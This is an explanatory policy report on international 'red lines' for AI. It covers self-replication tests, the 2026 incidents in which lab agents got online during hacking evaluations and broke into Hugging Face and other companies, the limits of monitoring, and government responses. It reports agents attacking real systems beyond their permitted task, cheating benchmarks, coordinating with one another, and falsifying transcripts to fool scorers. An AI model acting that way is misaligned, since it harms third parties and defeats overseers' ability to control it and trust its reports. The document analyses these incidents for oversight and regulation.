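UK AISI built RepliBench, which Black and colleagues described in 2025, to test those steps separately. Its 86 tasks cover obtaining money and computing power, extracting a model's parameters, installing them elsewhere and persisting there. The best of five models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 task groups, but in only nine on the hardest versions. Models could rent servers and extract parameters from weakly protected machines, but they struggled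 to pass identity checks and set up lasting copies. By December 2025 the institute was reporting success rates of about 60% for the leading models on its replication tests, up from 5% in 2023, though it still thought a real attempt would probably fail.

The incidents of 2026 provide evidence on some of these steps from outside the laboratory. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos 5 needed an email account during a hacking test that had accidentally gone online. The model tried and failed to get a phone number and the money to pay for one, then found an email provider that required neither. OpenAI's agents kept access to other companies' servers for days and used one stolen account as a relay and another for storage. An agent trying to survive on its own would need the same skills.

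In both cases the agents were seeking test answers or a passing score, and Anthropic says that Claude did not copy itself out in any of its first three incidents. The evidence therefore does not show an AI system sustaining itself on the internet without help. But the obstacles that stopped models in 2025 now look easier to overcome, and much of the remaining protection depends on how well companies guard their models' parameters.

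### The intrusions of 2026

The evidence on intrusion is much stronger, because intrusions have already happened to real companies. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden string. The agents were supposed to work alone and offline. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they found a way onto the internet, left messages for one another and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They took credentials and a limited amount of private data.

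OpenAI gave three outside researchers access to over a thousand transcripts. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack, although they realized it was out of scope and unethical. Many had impossible tasks. They had already worked out the flags by cheating, but wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had done so. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

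OpenAI judged its models' actions to be misaligned and called the incident a "warning shot". The tasks that triggered this behavior were mostly ones that none of its models had ever solved. By OpenAI's count, 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks were in this group, and they included 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident.

The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. It found four incidents in which Claude models had entered real systems, all in tests built by the same outside partner. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. An internal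 research model broke into unrelated accounts and stopped when it identified them as real. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into other parties' systems after it was unable to abandon its task.

In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since Claude had apparently believed that everything it encountered was simulated. In September, Anthropic revised that view and judged the models' behavior misaligned, citing recklessness and biased reasoning about the evidence. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run, with clearer signs that the surroundings were real. The model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic conceded that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said.

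This supports a rule about behavior. If the law depended on whether a model had honestly mistaken a real company for a simulation, the regulator would face months of contested analysis, as Anthropic did. Under a red line against intrusion, the regulator only has to ask whether the security company gave permission.

Google and Meta had similar incidents in tests run by Irregular, the outside firm that also ran the tests behind Anthropic's first three incidents. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Gemini entered three companies' systems in May and stopped once it identified them as real. Google said it had contacted the affected companies and that its testing partner had changed its procedures. According to Gold, in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, Meta said its model broke into one company's systems because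 Irregular had misconfigured the test, and promised a full account after an investigation. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security firm, told Osmonbekov (2026), for *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*, that she was surprised the AI companies had not been watching their models in real time.

A misconfiguration explains how these models got online, but not why they then attacked strangers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that UK AISI deliberately allowed internet access when it tested Mythos 5, and that in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. The institute's researchers later recreated the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often attacked even in situations where, when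 asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Models from other providers showed similar but less marked results.

The frequency of bad behavior varied enormously with the setting:

| Setting | Model | Runs that went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's July review of its own hacking tests | Several Claude models | 6 of 141,006 |
| UK AISI's test with internet access | Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 |
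| Anthropic's simulated replication | Mythos 5 | About 80% |
| Anthropic's simulated replication | Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 | About 30% |

The rows count somewhat different things, and the last two involve no real victims, but they show that one overall failure rate would be of little use to a regulator. At the rate in the first row, about one in 23,500, a test of 10,000 runs would find no failures about two times in three. Anthropic says it had never tried a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. More runs of the usual tests would not have revealed the problem, because those tests did not include that situation. Runs also cannot be assumed to be independent, since hundreds of the OpenAI agents were reading one another's messages.

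### Could monitoring have stopped them?

OpenAI and Anthropic had switched off safeguards for the tests to measure what their models could do, but both think the safeguards on their commercial products would have helped. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the company's production guardrails would have flagged the incident as unsafe. Anthropic found that the classifiers on Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents, and that its new live monitors reliably catch such behavior. These results are encouraging, but the companies already knew what to look for when they obtained them.

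Another of Anthropic's monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning after the event, did worse. It missed the Mythos 5 incident because it classified everything as simulated based on that reasoning. The transcripts may also be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, on a small scale and apparently to fool the automatic scorer rather than people. A regulator that relied on such records would want a second log that the agents could not access.

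*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected. Blocking network access and keeping parameters out of reach don't depend on those properties, so a safety case based on such physical limits should remain valid longer than one based on reading the model's reasoning.

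### The Hugging Face case under Russell's rule

The agents clearly intruded on Hugging Face, which had not given them permission. OpenAI's instructions to hack make no difference, because they concerned the benchmark's software. By the same definition, the agents also intruded on OpenAI, because they took administrator access to one of its research clusters without permission.

OpenAI was the provider because it developed the models and ran the test itself. Responsibility would be less obvious in the other cases, where an outside firm or a government institute ran the test. Under Russell's rule, the developer would still be responsible, even for a test in which the British government had left the internet connected.

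The withdrawal rule is hard to apply here because it depends on whether the system was on the market. Most of the damage came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so there was no product to withdraw. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released, also took part, reproducing one of the attacks and copying some private evaluation data into a public dataset. But they ran with reduced safeguards, so OpenAI could argue that the version its customers used had not broken into anything.

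Whether that argument succeeds depends on how the law defines "system". If the system is the model alone, OpenAI would have had to withdraw GPT-5.6 Sol from every customer until it could show that the model would not do this again. If the system is the model and its safeguards, OpenAI could have kept selling the model. The first definition better serves Russell's aim of making companies understand their models, but it would also make it very expensive for a company to test its model's worst behavior honestly.

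For the research model, the termination obligation would have mattered more than withdrawal. OpenAI (2026) reports that it deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access, which is roughly what such a duty would demand. It also delayed training runs. These steps came too late for Hugging Face, because a duty to shut down on detection depends on the developer recognizing the problem in time. An internal team had noticed the message board and forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in early July didn't understand what the agents were doing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such missed signals. The attack on Hugging Face began on 10 July, and OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the break-in.

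The gap is easy to close in the wording of a law. The Venice wording covers systems that companies "develop or deploy", so a red line modeled on it would apply during testing. The law could also require proof of isolation before anyone runs a dangerous test, and hold the developer liable for any resulting intrusion.

Anthropic found its incidents by searching its own files, and the two affected organizations it was initially able to reach had not noticed them. If every discovery led to a fine of 10% of annual revenue, as Russell proposed for products on the market, companies would have a strong reason not to search. A much lighter penalty for incidents that a company finds and promptly reports would keep some of the deterrent without rewarding companies for not looking.

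### What existing laws require

The main laws on advanced AI do not contain a red line against intrusion or self-replication. The EU's AI Act prohibits certain uses of AI. It also requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, protect their models against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The EU therefore has the remedy that Russell asked for, but no specific act by an AI system automatically triggers it.

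The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A test that was meant to stay in a simulation but ended up inside another company is hard to classify under this rule.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. They must also report any "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. Fines can reach $1 million per violation. Most of the incidents the law defines involve death, injury or a catastrophe, none of which occurred at Hugging Face. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents might fall within it, though a lawyer could argue that they were deceiving a scoring program and not the company.

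New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours for reporting. The original bill would have forbidden the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but amendments agreed with the governor brought the law close to California's. Under either state's law, a developer whose agents broke into another company could comply fully by following its own published plan and filing any required report on time.

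## The Global Call for AI Red Lines and how governments answered

The EU, California and New York can regulate only the developers under their jurisdiction, and companies warn that a strict rule in one country would let another take the lead. In September 2025, campaigners tried to remove that objection by asking governments to agree on the same limits everywhere. Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines on 22 September in New York, at the high-level meeting for the United Nations' 80th anniversary. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), The Future Society and Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley ran the campaign.

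The letter is four paragraphs long. Its signatories warn of engineered pandemics, mass unemployment, large-scale manipulation and growing difficulty keeping AI under human control. They urge governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, "with robust enforcement mechanisms".

### A demand without a list

The signatories do not endorse any particular red line. The campaign's website, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, gives only examples and leaves the definitions to future talks between scientists and diplomats. The examples of red lines on uses include AI control of nuclear launches, autonomous weapons that kill without meaningful human control, social scoring, and systems that pose as humans. The examples for behaviors include cyberattacks, help with weapons of mass destruction, self-replication, and systems that nobody can shut down.

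Most of these behaviors also appear on Russell's list or in the Beijing statement, but the wording does not really prohibit behavior. The self-replication example would ban developing and deploying systems *capable* of copying themselves without authorization, which makes it a capability threshold. The cyberattack example would ban the uncontrolled release of agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure. It would probably not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, since OpenAI never meant to release the model mainly responsible.

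One reader of the announcement doubted that bans on particular acts would restrain a system far more capable than people, and asked why the examples left out superintelligence. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who heads CeSIA, replied that a red line should also cover the precursors of such a system, and that this was the purpose of the line on self-improvement.

The organizers want any treaty to rest on three pillars: a clear list of prohibitions, verification that auditors can check, and an independent body, set up by the member states, to oversee the whole arrangement. National regulators would license advanced systems, audit them and punish violations. An international inspectorate modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency could check compliance across borders. The organizers also suggested a route through 2026:

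- A coalition of willing countries would promote red lines in the G7, the G20 and the BRICS group.
- The UN's new scientific panel on AI would publish a brief on which lines are clear and verifiable.
- Governments would endorse a first set of lines at the AI summit in Delhi in February.
- The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance would define the lines in an outcome document in Geneva in July.
- By the end of the year, either supporters would bring a resolution to the General Assembly inviting negotiations, or a group of ministers would open negotiations on a binding treaty.

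Even if every step had succeeded, treaty negotiations would only have been starting by the end of the year, whereas the letter asks for a finished agreement, with enforcement, by then. The smaller demand was much easier for governments to meet, and the organizers may have set the public one high to make it look reasonable.

### Who signed

More than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, and 70 organizations had signed by the launch, according to Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). By July 2026 the totals had passed 300 people and 90 organizations. The organizers counted nine "former heads of state or ministers" at launch and eleven later, but only three of the people named on the website had been heads of state: Mary Robinson of Ireland, Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia and Francisco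 Sagasti of Peru. Enrico Letta had been Italy's prime minister, and the others had been ministers, such as Yanis Varoufakis in Greece.

Some signatories work for the companies the red lines would restrain. OpenAI's co-founder Wojciech Zaremba and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed, as did Ian Goodfellow of Google DeepMind and Jason Clinton, who heads information security at Anthropic. The Chinese signatories include Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Yi Zeng and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu. The Chinese developer Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, signed as a company, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not.

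No government signed the letter, and neither did Sam Altman, Dario Amodei or Demis Hassabis, who run OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so it did not commit any state or the American laboratories to anything. It does show that senior scientists in the leading laboratories in both countries will support red lines in principle.

### The treaty precedents

The organizers argue that even hostile governments can agree on a minimum set of limits, since none gains from a disaster that crosses borders. They point out that governments negotiated the treaties on nuclear proliferation and biological weapons during the Cold War. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention have overseen the destruction of all declared stocks, more than 72,000 tonnes, and the Montreal Protocol phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Ahmet Üzümcü, who used to lead the chemical weapons inspectorate,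 signed the call.

These precedents show that rivals can agree on prohibitions, but they are weaker evidence that robust enforcement can be achieved within 15 months. Diplomats spent more than a decade negotiating the chemical weapons treaty. The biological weapons treaty still has no inspectorate, and the 2005 UN declaration on human cloning, another of the organizers' examples, is not binding. Manufacturers of ozone-destroying chemicals had substitutes to sell, whereas AI companies have no proven replacement for the large language model.

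Verification is harder too. An inspector can count artillery shells and watch a furnace destroy them. But a model is a file that anyone with access can copy, and even if it passes a long series of tests, an inspector cannot be sure that it will never break a rule.

If the great powers stay out, the organizers can point to the treaties against landmines and nuclear weapons, which coalitions of smaller countries produced although the largest military powers refused to join. But no state with nuclear weapons has joined the nuclear ban, and an AI treaty without the United States and China would leave out most of the companies building the most capable systems.

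A further criticism is that the letter does not specify the prohibitions. This made it easy to sign, even for people who would disagree about autonomous weapons, but it also gave governments nothing definite to accept or refuse. The organizers report that the same six areas of concern, including loss of control, offensive hacking and the manipulation of populations, kept coming up at their six workshops, held in five countries over six months. They see this as potential convergence. But people can agree that loss of control is a serious risk and still be far from agreeing on what a system must not do, because most of the difficulty lies in writing the rule.

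### The United States and China

The American government rejected "centralized global governance" of AI at the same General Assembly where Ressa announced the letter. Segerie argued that it had not rejected all international norms, because President Trump had also promised "an AI verification system that everyone can trust" to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention. Trump was offering to use AI to police weapons, though, and his offer did not include outside inspection of AI itself.

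The United States refused more bluntly a year later. On 22 September 2026, Trump told the General Assembly that his government rejected a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI and intended to encourage the technology, as quoted in Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The next day, the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the meeting that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

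The American case combines arguments about innovation and sovereignty. The strength of the innovation argument depends on the rule. A plain prohibition on breaking into computers would place little burden on a careful developer, but Russell's demand for proof before release could keep every current model off the market. The sovereignty argument applies to both rules if foreigners check compliance. Each state could instead inspect only its own companies, but then the United States and China would have to trust each other's reports.

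Two American chief executives asked the Security Council for more than their government would accept. Altman said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that people can align, monitor and keep them safe, which comes close to Russell's burden of proof. Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Such a ban is a use red line, and it would be an easy place to begin because a treaty already forbids the weapons. Yoshua Bengio told members that AI agents had taken actions "that would be crimes if committed by a human" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*).

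China is more supportive of the UN but not much more specific. It does not oppose international oversight within the UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). Shang and Tan (2026), writing for Xinhua in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, report that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called at the Security Council for cooperation and for equal attention to development and security. The Russian delegate wanted each state to decide on its own controls. Russell has long predicted that China would agree to red lines because every state wants to keep AI under human control. Fu's speech is compatible with that prediction but does not commit China to any prohibition.

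Washington and Beijing did reach what the Center on International Cooperation calls a narrow deal on AI incidents. Supporters of red lines need not dismiss it, since The Future Society argues that incident data provide the evidence for identifying, refining and enforcing the lines. But the two governments could exchange reports for years without prohibiting any AI behavior.

### From Delhi to New York

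The organizers' plan for 2026 fell behind schedule from the start. They held a workshop during the Delhi summit in February, but their account of the year's progress mentions no endorsement of red lines by the governments there. Russell said at a session in Delhi that the harms of AI cross borders and need coordinated governance. According to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, the concrete proposals from that session were incident reporting, an international response center and open-source safety tools.

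The July dialogue in Geneva did not settle the question of red lines either. On 7 September, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, was still calling for common safety limits and independent verification, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'* (2026). Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) argues that the summer's meetings mostly exposed a growing distance between the United States and China. The UN's scientific panel published a brief in September, but it was about misaligned agents, including those that attacked Hugging Face.

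Those attacks probably pushed governments to act more than the plan did. Speakers from 128 of the 194 delegations mentioned AI in the September 2026 debate, up from five in 2022. On the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had entered a government database of health statistics.

Two days earlier, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission had published a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The first list included Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, but not the United States, China, Britain or France. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the number of countries at 21 on 22 September. By 24 September the campaigners were citing more than 27 heads of state and government, but that figure counts leaders rather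 than countries, and Finland had supplied two.

The leaders note that AI systems have recently evaded safeguards in tests and gained unauthorized access to real systems. They ask companies to adopt mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a system crosses a capability threshold.

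The appeal therefore describes intrusion as a danger but does not prohibit it or any other act by an AI system. It is also not binding, so the "mandatory" tests will depend on the laws each country passes. Its third request resembles two of the campaign's three pillars, verification and an independent body. The appeal lacks the remaining pillar, a list of prohibitions, which the Global Call did not provide either.

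### The campaigners turn to self-improvement

CeSIA and The Future Society replied on 24 September together with AI Safety Connect, which holds meetings on AI safety alongside UN sessions. In AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), they welcome the leaders' appeal, recall the end-of-2026 deadline and, as their top priority, ask governments to restrict recursive self-improvement until developers can do it safely. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that makes their successors more capable, with little human involvement.

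The campaigners argue that AI already advances faster than institutions can respond, and that AI that improves itself would widen the gap. If they are right, a limit on self-improvement would give governments more time to write every other rule, but it is also one of the hardest limits to define. They suggest starting from the thresholds that companies have set for themselves and turning them into a common one that outsiders verify, which would be a capability threshold rather than a behavioral red line.

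Other parts of the statement are closer to Russell's proposal. Developers would have to demonstrate to an independent authority that their most capable systems meet safety requirements, including systems they use only internally. This requirement would have covered the research model behind most of the damage at Hugging Face. Auditors would decide what to test and could publish what they found.

By 28 September, 22 organizations and nine individuals had signed, far fewer than had signed the Global Call. One of the organizations, the Future of Life Institute, also answered the leaders directly. In *We must pressure AI companies*, the institute's policy director, Brakel (2026), called for immediate limits on the use of recursive self-improvement.

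### Promises in Washington and Paris

The American government preferred to get promises from companies. On 29 September, AI executives signed an accord at the White House to "self-police", according to Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026). The accord is voluntary and has only "moral" force. Each company judges its own conduct, so it would face only the consequences it chose to accept for an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face.

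On 9 November, President Macron of France gathered governments and companies for a separate declaration, the Paris Call. Published lists of its signatories differ. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries, including France, Britain, Japan and Canada, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts six countries and ten companies. The American treasury secretary took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

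The signatories promise common evaluation methods, faster warnings about serious incidents, and confidential channels for whistleblowers. Developers also agree to build mechanisms that can shut down "model operations within their control", including during training and internal use. No other declaration that year comes as close to Russell's termination obligation, and this one goes further than his original rule by covering systems that are not yet on the market. But it doesn't cover a copy running on a stranger's server, which is outside the developer's control and is the case Russell originally wanted the obligation to address.

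The Paris Call does not prohibit any named behavior either. It is a diplomatic declaration with no penalties, and it leaves safety standards to national authorities. CeSIA, whose director helped lead the Global Call, complained that it was too weak.

### The deadline

On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, closed a summit on AI safety in Barbados by urging member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) also reports that participants wanted support for an international initiative to keep the most advanced models under human control. Guterres's deadline would fall in November 2027, almost a year after the date in the Global Call. Britain hopes to take international AI standards to the 2027 G20, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité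 internationale de l'IA* (2026).

In early December 2026, less than four weeks before the deadline, governments had not met the signatories' main demand. They had not concluded an international agreement forbidding AI systems to copy themselves or break into computers, and they had created no body to enforce one. The organizers' smaller target was to open negotiations on a binding treaty, and neither the Call for Control nor the Paris Call did so. The countries behind the Call for Control had agreed only to explore an institution that might one day verify such limits. The two states whose companies it would most need to inspect were not part of that agreement.
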